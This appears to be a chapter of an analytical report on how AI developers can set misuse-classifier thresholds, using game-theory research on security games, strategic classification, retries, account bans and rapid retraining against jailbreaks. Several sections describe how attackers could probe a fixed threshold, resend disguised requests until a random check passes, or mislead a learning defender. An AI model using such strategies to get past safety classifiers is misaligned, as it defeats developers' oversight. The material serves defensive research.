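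### Several types of attacker

The standard model of uncertain payoffs is the Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender lists the possible types of attacker, gives each type its own payoffs and a probability, and chooses the rule with the lowest average loss when every type plays its best response. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) describes DOBSS, a program that does this calculation and that the Los Angeles airport used to schedule its guards. The problem is NP-hard when there are several types, but DOBSS can solve cases of practical size.

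Suppose that 90% of attackers value success at 0.6 and 10% value it at 0.9. If *u* is drawn from 0 to 0.6, the defender loses 0.12 from false positives and 0.10 from the keener attackers, or 0.22 in total. Drawing *u* from 0 to 0.9 would deter everyone, but the defender would lose 0.27, so it does better by tolerating some attacks. The wider range is better once the keener type makes up more than 15% of attackers, or more than 1.5% if a successful attack does ten times as much harm. A rare type can therefore determine the best rule if it does enough damage, and the defender is likely to know least about the rarest types.

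### Attackers who respond imperfectly

A list of types still assumes that each attacker responds perfectly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that this assumption produces brittle classifiers. If everybody knows the rule and responds exactly, a tiny change in the threshold can change the behaviour of a whole group at once. They point out that such jumps are often absent from real data. The running example has such a jump at a fixed threshold of *u* = 0.60, where the loss drops to 0.36. If attackers' values were spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, half of them would still attack at 0.60 and the loss would be 0.86. The defender would do better with a threshold of 0.70, where the loss would be 0.49.

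They also show that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, assuming exact best responses leads to the optimal rule that places the heaviest burden on people who deserve a good result. If even a small share of people don't respond strategically, there may be no desirable stable point, meaning a classifier that is the best one for the data that results from its use. Their alternative adds noise to people's responses, which smooths the jump.

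A defender can plan for imperfect attackers by guarding against a range of responses, without estimating how likely each one is. Pita and colleagues assume that the attacker may choose any action whose payoff is within ε of the best, and will choose the one that is worst for the defender. In the running example with ε = 0.01, the best range for a random threshold, starting at 0, runs to about 0.74 and limits the loss to 0.25. With ε = 0.05, it runs to about 0.89 and the loss can reach 0.44. A fixed threshold just above *u* = 0.65 is then slightly better, with a loss of 0.42, because the attacker would have to give up more than 0.05 in payoff to get past it. So the advantage of a simple random threshold depends on attackers being fairly precise.

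Their method, COBRA, also allows for anchoring, the tendency of people with little evidence to treat all possibilities as equally likely. If the defender takes one of *n* actions with probability *x*, the attacker perceives

*x′* = *α*/*n* + (1 − *α*)*x*,

where *α* is 1 for somebody who has seen nothing and 0 for somebody who has observed the defence perfectly. Applied to a classifier that blocks 95% of harmful requests, an *α* of 0.5 would make the attacker think it blocks about 73%. Anchoring makes a strong classifier look weaker than it is, and a weak one stronger.

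*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues) describes a later method, MATCH, which keeps the defender's loss from any mistake by the attacker below *β* times the attacker's own loss from it, with no cut-off at ε. In the running example, a range from 0 to *w* achieves this with *β* = 1/(*w* − 0.6), which is 10 for *w* = 0.7, 5 for *w* = 0.8 and 2.5 for *w* = 1. A developer would choose *β* according to how much damage it could tolerate from an attacker who attacks when staying away would have been better for the attacker.

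### Quantal response

Quantal response, by contrast, gives every possible mistake a probability. In its usual form, the logit model, an attacker chooses action *a* with probability

*P*(*a*) = *e*<sup>*λU*(*a*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *e*<sup>*λU*(*b*)</sup>,

where *U*(*a*) is the average payoff from *a* and the sum covers all the available actions. The parameter *λ* measures how closely the attacker's choices follow the payoffs. At *λ* = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as *λ* grows the choice approaches a best response. Costly mistakes are always less likely than cheap ones.

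Suppose the attacker in the running example can stay away, disguise by 0.3 or disguise by 0.6, and success is worth 0.6. The table gives the defender's loss when it draws *u* from 0 to *w*.

| Upper end of the range, *w* | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 10 | *λ* = 50 | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
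| 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When *w* is 0.6, all three options are worth 0 on average, so the attacker chooses each a third of the time whatever *λ* is. Widening the range makes the attacks less attractive, but a logit attacker mostly stays away only once the difference in payoffs is noticeable. Any of these thresholds helps less against a less accurate attacker.

However, the model's predictions depend on how finely the modeller lists the attacker's options. If the attacker can also disguise by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5, the loss for *w* = 0.7 and *λ* = 50 rises from 0.22 to 0.29, although the attacker's aims and costs are the same. Two wordings can differ in countless ways, so anyone applying the model to a misuse classifier has to decide which differences count as separate options.

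### Experiments with human attackers

Researchers have tested these methods in experiments where people played the attacker in a computer game. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California co-authored all of those described here. In the 2010 study by Pita and colleagues, three pirates guarded eight doors, modelled on the eight terminals at the Los Angeles airport, and each subject chose one door to rob. The researchers varied the payoffs, how much the subjects could observe, and the method for placing the pirates. Across 2,960 games with 218 people, the method that combined robustness with anchoring earned the defender significantly more than existing methods. In some cases, the optimal strategy against a perfectly rational attacker did worse than simple baselines.

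In 2011, Yang and colleagues published a method based on quantal response that beat the previous leading methods. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) reports that MATCH then beat this method in tests on more than 100 sets of payoffs, even after researchers had re-estimated *λ* from plenty of data. This suggested that modelling attackers' mistakes was of little use.

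Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the problem was the payoffs in the formula, not the randomness. They replaced the average payoff with a weighted sum of three numbers the subjects could see on the screen: the chance that a guard covered the target, the reward for success and the penalty for getting caught. They estimated the weights from ten games played by 33 people, then checked the predictions on 100 other sets of payoffs. The distribution of people's choices was statistically consistent with the new model in 51% of those sets, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

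The estimated weights were −9.85 for the chance that a target was guarded, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. Raising the chance of a guard by 10 percentage points deterred people as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points or making the penalty 6.6 points worse. For a target with a reward of 5 and a penalty of −5 that was guarded three-eighths of the time, someone maximising their average payoff would treat the same increase as equal to only 1.6 points of reward or 2.7 of penalty. If people who misuse AI behave similarly, catching more of them will deter misuse better than harsher punishment, and by a wider margin than their payoffs would suggest.

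The full study covered 547 people and 11,102 games. It compared MATCH with defences based on the weighted model, on 22 sets of payoffs in each setting.

| Attackers | Targets / guards | Weighted model significantly better | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 / 3 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 / 3 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, old weights | 24 / 9 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
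| Online workers, new weights | 24 / 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The researchers chose payoffs for which the methods recommended different strategies, so the gap would probably be smaller in a typical game. The gap also narrowed when they improved MATCH. A version with the same weights and a tuned *β* lost to the weighted model five times and beat it three times. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing what people pay attention to, which a robust method can also use.

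The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. Nguyen and colleagues estimated a *λ* of 0.91 for them and 0.77 for the online workers, so professional training brought people only slightly closer to a best response. When one target was worth a point more than another on average, an expert was about 2.5 times as likely to choose it, and an online worker about 2.2 times. Against the experts, a defence planned for perfectly rational attackers did worse than one planned with the weighted model for all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly worse for 19.

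A value of *λ* can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the payoffs. Rewards in these games went up to 10. If 10 corresponds to the 0.6 that success is worth in the running example, the online workers' *λ* becomes about 13, close to the *λ* = 10 column above. Against people like them, the defender would do much worse than the theoretical 0.12.

Unlike people who might misuse an AI model, the subjects in the experiments had to attack something. The whole purpose of the random threshold is deterrence, but the experiments show only how people choose among targets, not what makes them stay away.

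### Insurance against the wrong model

Even a defender who has the wrong *λ* may do better by planning for the attacker's mistakes than by ignoring them. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) simulates a defender who places decoys in a computer network and an attacker who chooses which machine to attack. It compares the usual optimal commitment with one planned for a logit attacker. The second did better in all 144 combinations of four games, six assumed values of *λ* and six true values.

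In the game they report in most detail, the margins were small, between 0.03 and 0.49 on payoffs of around −77. Both commitments put decoys on nearly the same machines. But the usual one left five machines equally attractive to the attacker and relied on the attacker choosing one that suited the defender. A logit attacker spreads its attacks evenly over all five. In another game, the same optimistic assumption led the defender to expect −63 when it would actually get about −80.

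Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% across 25 other combinations of settings. These gains are hard to reconcile with the detailed results, where the average payoff improves by about 0.25%, from −77.44 to −77.25. There is better evidence that the advantage is consistent than that it is large, and Rahman and colleagues describe the absolute margins as modest.

As a harder test, Rahman and colleagues tried the unchanged quantal commitment against 18 simulated attackers, including some whose mistakes didn't follow the logit formula. It did better than the usual commitment against 12, about equally well against two, and worse by 0.12 to 0.24 against four. Those four included attackers who usually chose the exact best response and otherwise picked at random, so there were few mistakes to plan for.

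In a smaller network, an attacker of intermediate rationality did the most damage. The defender's best achievable payoff was −47.3 when *λ* was 0.1, −51.2 when it was 0.5, and close to −48.9 when it was very large. An attacker in between wastes fewer attacks than one who chooses almost at random, and is harder to predict and steer than a perfectly rational one.

For a defender with no data, Rahman and colleagues suggest a *λ* of 5, and they cite human experiments that typically found values between 0.5 and 2. Payoffs in the Rahman game can be about ten times as large as in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, so the same *λ* describes a far more accurate attacker. The Rahman simulations therefore provide little evidence about attackers as error-prone as the people in those experiments.

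### Attackers who pretend to be another type

A defender can also try to learn the attacker's payoffs by trying different rules and recording the responses. An attacker who knows this can respond as if their payoffs were different. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a success at A, 1 from a success at B, and nothing from a failure.

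| What the attacker does | Guard at A / B | Attacker's average payoff | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds truthfully | 75% / 25% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Acts as if A were worth 1 | 50% / 50% | 1.50 | −0.50 |

The attacker gets the defender to guard A less by pretending not to care much about it. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games like this one, the attacker can always do best by leading the defender to play its maximin strategy, which gives the defender the highest payoff it can guarantee against any attacker. The defender has then learned nothing useful from its data, because it could have worked out that strategy without any.

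Their remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a policy that specifies a response to each type of attacker it might appear to face. In the example, the defender could guard B slightly less than half the time whenever the attacker seems to value the targets equally. An attacker who really had those payoffs would strictly prefer B, so an impostor must also attack B to pass as that type. Doing so earns the impostor only about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would get from being truthful.

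*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea when the defender knows how common each type is. In its example, a ranger protects two areas from a poacher who is equally likely to be type A or type B. The ranger would get 0.5 against a known type A and 0 against a known type B. But a type A poacher gains by imitating type B, so a ranger who believes the imitation always gets 0. The Bayesian solution, which is the best single strategy for both types, also gives the ranger 0. A policy that leads apparent type Bs to attack the second area lowers the ranger's payoff against true type Bs to −0.005, but it makes imitation unprofitable for type A, so the ranger's average payoff rises to about 0.25.

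Even approximating the best policy of this kind is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games, although the paper on learning defenders gives a fast method for security games with a finite list of types. For an unknown or infinite list, it suggests a random policy modelled on quantal response, which makes it harder for an impostor to predict which target it will have to attack. In simulations with randomly generated types, ignoring deception made little difference, but it mattered much more when the list included a type whose gains were exactly the defender's losses, because other attackers then had a useful type to imitate.

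Both papers assume that an impostor never stops pretending. In the running example, this assumption would make deception pointless. An attacker who values success at 0.6 could pretend to value it at only 0.3 by staying away whenever *w* was 0.3 or more. The defender would then set *w* at 0.3, and the attacker would have to keep staying away to maintain the pretence. If it stopped pretending and disguised by 0.3, it would gain 0.3. Gan and colleagues leave out this possibility because the defender would notice the change, but being noticed hardly matters to an attacker who needs only one success.

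Few individual attackers would have reason to pretend for long, because a developer sets one threshold from the behaviour of many people. An attacker who holds back gives up successes while barely changing the estimate. Deception makes more sense for a large operation, such as the resellers with thousands of accounts, whose traffic could make up a noticeable share of the data.

### What misuse data can reveal

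*Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) studies a defender who sees some context before each attack, such as the field in which a customer uses an AI model, and tries to learn from it which type of attacker to expect. The paper shows that the defender can sometimes learn the right strategy even when it can't reliably learn to predict the type, because confusing two types matters only if they call for different strategies. But the paper assumes that the defender knows every type's payoffs in advance and finds out after each round which type it faced, whereas a developer usually finds out only about attackers it catches.

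A log of blocked requests can look the same whether the defense succeeds or fails, because it omits both the attackers who stay away and those who get through. Suppose the defender in the running example draws *u* from 0 to 0.6. An attacker who values success at 0.5 stays away, while one who values it at 0.7 disguises by 0.6 and gets through every time. The log contains only false positives in both cases, but the defender loses 0.12 in the first and 1.12 in the second.

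Data on caught attackers can also misrepresent what attackers prefer. Suppose 100 attackers divide evenly between two equally rewarding routes, and the developer catches 90% on the first and 10% on the second. It sees 45 attackers on the first route and 5 on the second. If it fitted a quantal-response model to these 50 people, *λ* would be negative, as if attackers preferred to be caught. Dividing each count by the catch rate corrects this only if the developer knows the rate for people who are trying to avoid detection. If the true rate on the second route were 1%, those 5 people would represent 500 attackers rather than 50.

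In the logit model, how often attackers choose one method over another depends only on the difference between the two payoffs, so a developer couldn't learn how either compares with staying away, even from a complete record of attacks. The developer needs that comparison for deterrence. The developer also couldn't use the record to separate *λ* from the size of the payoffs, because doubling one and halving the other gives the same probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues could estimate *λ* for their subjects because they had set the payoffs themselves. In their weighted model, they fixed *λ* at 1, so the weights include its effect. A developer who plans for a logit attacker needs only the product of *λ* and the payoffs, but one who plans for exact best responses needs the payoffs themselves.

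To learn about attackers who got through, a developer has to look at requests that passed. Reviewing them at random is slow. If 10 in a million passed conversations are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one, assuming they recognised it. Searching just below a fixed threshold is more promising, because attackers who know the threshold use no more disguise than they need. An unusually large number of requests there would suggest adaptation, although honest users who rephrase blocked requests would add to that number.

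Such a cluster would still show only that the attackers value success more than they mind the disguise needed to reach that score. The developer could roughly estimate the value of success by tightening the rule for a random group of accounts and seeing at what point the cluster disappears. This wouldn't work if the attackers in that group moved to accounts with the looser rule.

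## Whether the threshold stays fixed

A threshold can be fixed in three senses. It can be the same for every request, so that resending a blocked request gets the same result. It can stay the same when the classifier is updated. And it can ignore a user's history, so that someone with fifty blocked requests faces the same threshold as a new user. The leader-follower models mostly assume all three because they end after one round, which leaves no chance to resend a request, retrain the classifier or check a user's history.

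### Trying again

In the running example, a defender who committed to drawing *u* at random between 0 and 0.6 lost only 0.12, but that figure was for an attacker who makes one attempt.

Suppose the defender draws *u* once and keeps it. The attacker then learns from each try whether *u* is above or below some value, and a well-chosen try halves the remaining range. Six yes-or-no answers narrow a range of 0.6 to 0.6/64, or just under 0.01. From then on the attacker needs barely more disguise than *u* and gains about 0.6 − *u* from each attack, which averages 0.3, as much as if the threshold had leaked. The search is most useful to an attacker who plans many attacks, since one who needs a single success can stop at the first request that passes.

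The defender can make the search useless by redrawing *u* for every request, because the attacker then learns nothing about the next draw from an answer. But the attacker can resend the same text and hope for a draw that lets it through. A disguise of 0.1 passes one time in six, so the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − (5/6)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.84.

Whether retries ruin deterrence depends on how much effort each one takes. If the attacker had to repeat the full effort of disguising the request for every try, each try would be worth 0 on average, and so would ten tries together. But the attacker only has to reword a request once and can then send it any number of times. If resending takes no effort, a very slightly disguised request eventually gets through and leaves the attacker with nearly the full 0.6. The defender then loses 1.12, more than with no classifier.

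A threshold fixed at *u* = 0.6 avoids both problems, because the attacker has nothing to learn about it and no smaller disguise ever passes. However, it leaves the defender with a loss of 0.36. Randomising reduces that loss by 0.24, but only if the defender penalises failed tries heavily.

### What a ban has to cost

Suppose that each blocked try costs the attacker *k*, for example because the developer closes the account. The attacker pays for the disguise once and retries until something passes. With *u* redrawn between 0 and 0.6 each time, a disguise of *d* fails 0.6/*d* − 1 times on average before it succeeds, so the attacker's average payoff is

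0.6 − *d* − *k*(0.6/*d* − 1) = (0.6 − *d*)(1 − *k*/*d*).

This is positive for any *d* between *k* and 0.6. To deter the attacker, the penalty for each failure therefore has to be at least 0.6, the full value of the attack. The penalty replaces the loss from disguise, which the attacker no longer incurs on each retry, and no attacker would consider a disguise that loses more than 0.6.

A smaller penalty still helps a defender who adjusts the distribution to it. Deterrence requires that a disguise of *d* pass with probability at most *k*/(*k* + 0.6 − *d*). The last column of the table gives the loss from false positives when the defender sets each probability at that limit.

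| Penalty per failure, *k* | Attacker's best disguise against uniform *u* | Average failures before success | Attacker's payoff | Smallest loss that deters, with an adjusted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.06 | 9 | 0.486 | 0.33 |
| 0.024 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.384 | 0.29 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | None | – | 0 | 0.08 |

A penalty equal to a quarter of the attack's value halves the loss from 0.36 to 0.18. A loss of 0.08 is less attractive than it looks, because the defender could reach it only by letting half of all undisguised attacks through and relying on the penalty alone to discourage them.

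In practice, *k* is roughly what the attacker loses with the old account plus the price of a new one. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) reports that Facebook's engineers measured a fake account's value over its lifetime, so catching it early reduced the amount an attacker could sensibly invest in making more. Stolen accounts were worth more than fake ones because real friends already trusted them, and attackers used them more carefully. Attackers also ran fake accounts in parallel to get around per-account limits.

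The price of an account doesn't depend on what the buyer wants it for, so a ban that deters someone who wants to send spam for free will do little against someone for whom success is worth the price of a hundred accounts. The reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that replacements are cheap for a commercial operation.

Bans also fall on honest users. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests at random, a customer who sends 2,000 requests a year has a 63% chance of at least one block. No developer could then close accounts at the first block, but waiting longer makes deterrence much harder. Suppose the defender bans an account only after its third block. An attacker who disguises by 0.5 passes five times in six, so the chance of three failures in a row is only 1 in 216. This attacker gains 0.1 from a success, so the penalty for losing the account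 would have to be about 21.5, or 36 times the value of the attack, to outweigh the gain. As the disguise approaches 0.6, the required penalty rises without limit. The defender would have to keep *u* close to 0.6 much more often, and would lose part of the saving from randomisation.

A user's history can be more informative than a count of blocks, because a series of near-identical requests with falling scores is more suspicious than the same number of unrelated blocks spread over a year. But an honest user who rephrases a blocked question produces the same series. False positives also fall mostly on people such as security engineers, whose ordinary work looks dangerous, so a rule based on history penalizes the same people repeatedly. Facebook had milder responses than closing an account, including blocking a single action or asking the user to prove their identity.

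Facebook could also hide its response. An attacker using a suspected phishing account could still see the messages they sent, but the intended victims could not, so the attacker didn't learn which messages were blocked and couldn't use that to search for the threshold. An AI developer can rarely do this because the attacker reads the model's answer. The closest equivalent was Anthropic's short-lived hidden limit on requests about AI development.

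### Who leads when both sides keep updating

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) argues that relative speed determines who leads. The paper calls a decision-maker proactive if it updates its classifier more slowly than people adapt, and reactive if it updates faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, the operator leads, and spammers do best to write whatever gets past the filter. If the operator retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead. The current filter hardly matters to them, and they have to choose emails that will do well against the filter the operator trains in response.

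Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who took the leader's role by logging off together so that the company's pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares. The drivers then logged back on.

Their first main result is that a proactive decision-maker can reach the equilibrium in which it leads, while a reactive one ends up at the equilibrium in which the other side leads. Neither side needs to know the other's payoffs in advance. The proactive decision-maker tries small random changes to its rule and moves in the direction that reduces its loss. Its total excess loss over *T* updates grows no faster than *T*<sup>3/4</sup>, so the bound on its average excess loss falls as *T*<sup>−1/4</sup>. Halving it takes sixteen times as many updates, which is many for a developer that changes its classifier four times in six months.

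The proof also assumes that the decision-maker's loss, once people have adapted, is a convex function of the rule, so a gradual search can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. The loss in the running example isn't convex, because it rises with *u* until it drops at 0.6. A defender who started near 0 and raised *u* a little would go back to 0 and never find the drop.

For the reactive case, the theorem describes the limit in which the decision-maker has time to settle on its best response before the people adapting to it move again. Those people must also learn well enough that, in the long run, no fixed choice would have served them better on average.

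It may seem odd that anyone would prefer to follow, given how much commitment was worth in the earlier models. In a zero-sum game with fixed actions, however, following is never worse. If *L*(*μ*, *θ*) is the decision-maker's loss when the other side does *μ* and the decision-maker uses rule *θ*, then

max<sub>*μ*</sub> min<sub>*θ*</sub> *L*(*μ*, *θ*) ≤ min<sub>*θ*</sub> max<sub>*μ*</sub> *L*(*μ*, *θ*).

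The decision-maker chooses after seeing *μ* on the left side, and chooses first on the right. The two sides are equal only if there is a Nash equilibrium in fixed actions, and otherwise the follower has an advantage. The running example is not zero-sum, but following helps there too. A defender who could see the disguise before choosing *u* would set *u* just above it, so no attack would ever pay and the defender would lose nothing, compared with a loss of 0.36 from committing to a fixed threshold or 0.12 from a random one.

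Zrnic and colleagues' second main result is that both sides can prefer the decision-maker to follow. Their simplest case is linear regression, where a decision-maker predicts an outcome from a feature that everyone can inflate by up to *B*. Suppose the feature's true weight is 1 and everyone inflates it by *m*. A decision-maker who fits its rule to the inflated data then gives the feature a weight of 1/(1 + *m*²). Inflation therefore raises the predicted outcomes by *m*/(1 + *m*²), which is highest at *m* = 1. Beyond that point, more inflation reduces the gain because the weight falls proportionally faster than *m* rises. The table applies their formulas with *B* = 2 and no random noise.

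| Who leads | Inflation | Gain to the people inflating | Decision-maker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The people it scores | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When people lead, they change their features less out of self-interest, and the decision-maker benefits too. The example is somewhat artificial, because a rule with a constant term could subtract a shift that everyone makes. The result for logistic regression, a standard classification method, doesn't have this weakness, because only people whom an accurate rule would reject change their features. Both sides still do at least as well when those people lead as when the decision-maker leads, whatever the original data look like.

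Zrnic and colleagues tested this in simulations with 100 data points and 50,000 rounds, in which the faster side made 100 or 200 updates for each update by the slower one. With a manipulation budget of 2, both sides did better when the people being classified led, provided that 10% or 50% of them deserved a favourable result. At 90%, the order made no difference in the long run, and with a budget of 1 it made no difference at any of the three percentages. In a version where manipulation carried a penalty instead of being limited by a budget, the gap narrowed as the penalty rose. The simulated players are the same kind that the theorems describe, so the simulations check the mathematics but provide little evidence about how real people behave.

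The model assumes the other side moves at a fixed pace, but attackers on an AI system move at different paces. Somebody who tests six requests in an afternoon adapts faster than any developer can retrain, so the developer leads. The same developer follows against somebody who needs months of help with a weapon, because that attacker adapts more slowly than the developer retrains. Zrnic and colleagues also point out that if both sides could choose their pace and both wanted to lead, each would try to move more slowly than the other, and the interaction might never start.

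### When a quick reaction helps

A defender who follows gets the advantage only by reacting before most of the harm is done. Suppose the 0.6 in the running example comes from ten uses of the same disguise, each worth 0.06 to the attacker, and the defender notices and patches the weakness after the second use. The attacker can then gain at most 0.12 from a disguise, so *u* = 0.12 is enough for deterrence.

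| Uses before the patch | *u* needed for deterrence | Loss from false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 10 (no patch in time) | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The loss is proportional to the square of the number of uses, so patching after two uses cuts it by 96%. This assumes the attacker has to build a new disguise from scratch after each patch. If most of the old disguise can be reused, the next attempt takes less work and the defender needs a larger *u*.

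If the first use does all the harm, a faster patch does not help deter the attacker. An attacker who wants one set of instructions gets the whole 0.6 before anybody can react, so deterrence needs *u* = 0.6 however fast the patch arrives. A fast patch still keeps other people from copying the method. Its effect on the attacker depends on how many uses come before the patch, not on how many hours pass, and an attacker who expects a patch within a day can use many accounts to fit ten uses into an hour.

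### Evidence on rapid updates

In late 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues published *Rapid Response*, the best-known test of fast patching. They observed that attackers had publicly broken many new defences within hours of release, and proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block whole families of them after seeing a few examples. Their benchmark covered six known types of jailbreak and three main models (GPT-4o and small models from Meta and Mistral). For each type, the defender saw one or a few successful examples, and a language model generated about 1,000 similar ones as training material.

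The best of the five methods retrained the classifier that screens inputs. After seeing one example of each type of attack, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. Without the generated examples, an average of 12% of attacks across both groups succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. A filter that matched text patterns also did well on familiar attacks but much worse on variants.

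Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, partly because the researchers reset the threshold after retraining to keep the refusal rate where it had been. They also note that the original classifier had probably never been trained on the WildChat conversations they used as harmless requests, so some of the improvement may have come from exposure to that data.

The benchmark tests how the defender reacts once, but not how attackers then respond. The researchers wrote the variants in advance, so nobody was trying to get past the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues say that attackers who knew the method might find ways to exploit it. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens, which is often the hardest part. They acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can cause substantial harm.

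Anthropic used the same approach in a real product when it retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in June 2026. The retrained classifier stopped the reported bypass about as well as the benchmark would suggest, but it also added false positives. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), Amazon engineers gave their report to the US Commerce Department on 12 June, and the model came back nineteen days later. Those nineteen days included negotiations with the government as well as the retraining. Anthropic says the government's order covered only foreign nationals, but that it had no reliable way to check nationality and so suspended the model for everyone. Nobody could use the bypass on Fable 5 while it was offline, though few developers would choose to block a bypass by suspending the model.

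Facebook's account describes a much faster cycle. By March 2011 its system was making 25 billion checks a day, and engineers could load new rules and models without restarting anything. Stein and colleagues divide the contest with attackers into four phases. First the attack runs unnoticed, then the defender detects it and prepares a response, then the response works without the attacker realising, and finally the attacker looks for a way around it. The defender tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. It can lengthen the last by relying on features that are hard to change, such as the attacker's network rather than the wording of a message, which is another way of raising the disguise cost.

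In the one attack for which they give a timeline, phishers began with a few accounts and used each batch of stolen passwords to send more messages. The system detected the attack in the eighth hour and reduced its volume as it returned the stolen accounts to their owners. Most of the damage from an attack that grows this way comes late, so an early response prevents much of it.

Stein and colleagues conclude that speed can matter more than accuracy. They would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000. This comparison leaves out how many innocent users the rule covers. The extra percentage point means 10,000 more false positives if the rule covers a million innocent users, which seems acceptable for protecting 99,000 people, but a million more if it covers a hundred million. Fast, rough rules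 therefore make most sense when they cover few innocent users. The evidence is also one company's description of its own system, with no comparison against a slower response.

### Attackers who wait

Attackers can manipulate a defender who reacts quickly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study an attacker who returns many times and knows how the defender learns. The attacker values a payoff in the next round at *γ* times the same payoff now, where *γ* is below 1, and may give up an immediate gain to teach the defender something false.

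Suppose the defender in the running example draws *u* from 0 to 0.5 and will reduce the upper limit to 0.3 if it sees no attacks. An attacker who wants one success can disguise by 0.5 now and gain 0.1, or stay away until the limit drops and gain 0.3. With *γ* = 0.9, waiting is better only if the limit drops within ten rounds.

Their remedy applies this idea by delaying the use of new information. If the defender waits *D* rounds before acting on anything the attacker does, and no payoff is above 1, the attacker's total gain from misleading it is worth at most *γ*<sup>*D*</sup>/(1 − *γ*) today. With *γ* = 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds brings this below 0.01. With *γ* = 0.99, it takes 917 rounds. The attacker then has no reason to accept an immediate payoff more than 0.01 below that of a best response, and the defender can use any learning method that tolerates errors of that size. Haghtalab and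 colleagues prove that the defender does no worse against the patient attacker than such a method would against one who makes small mistakes.

The delay itself adds fairly little to the defender's loss in their models. For strategic classification, their bound on the defender's total excess loss grows only with the fourth root of the attacker's time horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound roughly doubles when the attacker looks sixteen times as far ahead.

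Delay is a weaker remedy, however, once a defence deters the attacker. If the defender draws *u* from 0 to 0.6, the attacker loses nothing by staying away, so even a distant chance of gaining 0.3 is worth waiting for. The theorem allows this because staying away is already a best response. Anthropic's published warning that its classifiers might change gives a patient attacker some reason to wait.

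A developer can follow both the advice of Haghtalab and colleagues to react slowly and the advice of the work on rapid response to react quickly. It can tighten a classifier as soon as it sees a new attack and loosen it only after a long delay, because the attacker in the example gains by getting the developer to loosen it. Someone who wants to make the product annoying to use could also exploit fast tightening, but most attackers don't have that goal.

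An attacker may also wait because the occasion isn't important enough. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model somebody who has found a weakness in a target's computers and must decide when to use it. Using it may reveal it, but the target may also fix it by chance in the meantime. They define persistence, *P*, as the probability that an unused method still works a year later, and stealth, *S*, as the probability that it still works a year later if the attacker uses it. The attacker uses the method whenever the stakes, *s*, reach a level *T*. Its value is then

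*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) *G*(*T*) / [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) *w*(*P* − *S*)],

where *G*(*T*) is the average stake when the attacker uses the method and *w* is how much a payoff next year is worth today. In their main example *w* is 0.9, and the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. The table gives some of their results, with descriptions that apply them to a classifier.

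| Developer's practice | Persistence | Stealth | Lowest stakes at which the attacker acts | Value of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely retrains, rarely notices attacks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 12.50 |
| Rarely retrains, notices some attacks | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| Rarely retrains, notices most attacks | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| Retrains often, whether or not it sees attacks | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 4.27 |

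The method is worth almost equally little to the attacker in the last two rows, but the attacker behaves differently. When the developer only reacts to attacks, attackers have a reason to save a good bypass for something important. Retraining on a schedule as well gives them a reason to use it straight away, when less is at stake and the developer can learn from it. This matters more if a few occasions are far more valuable than the rest. If the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, the attacker in the second row waits for 8, which comes up in only half of all years.

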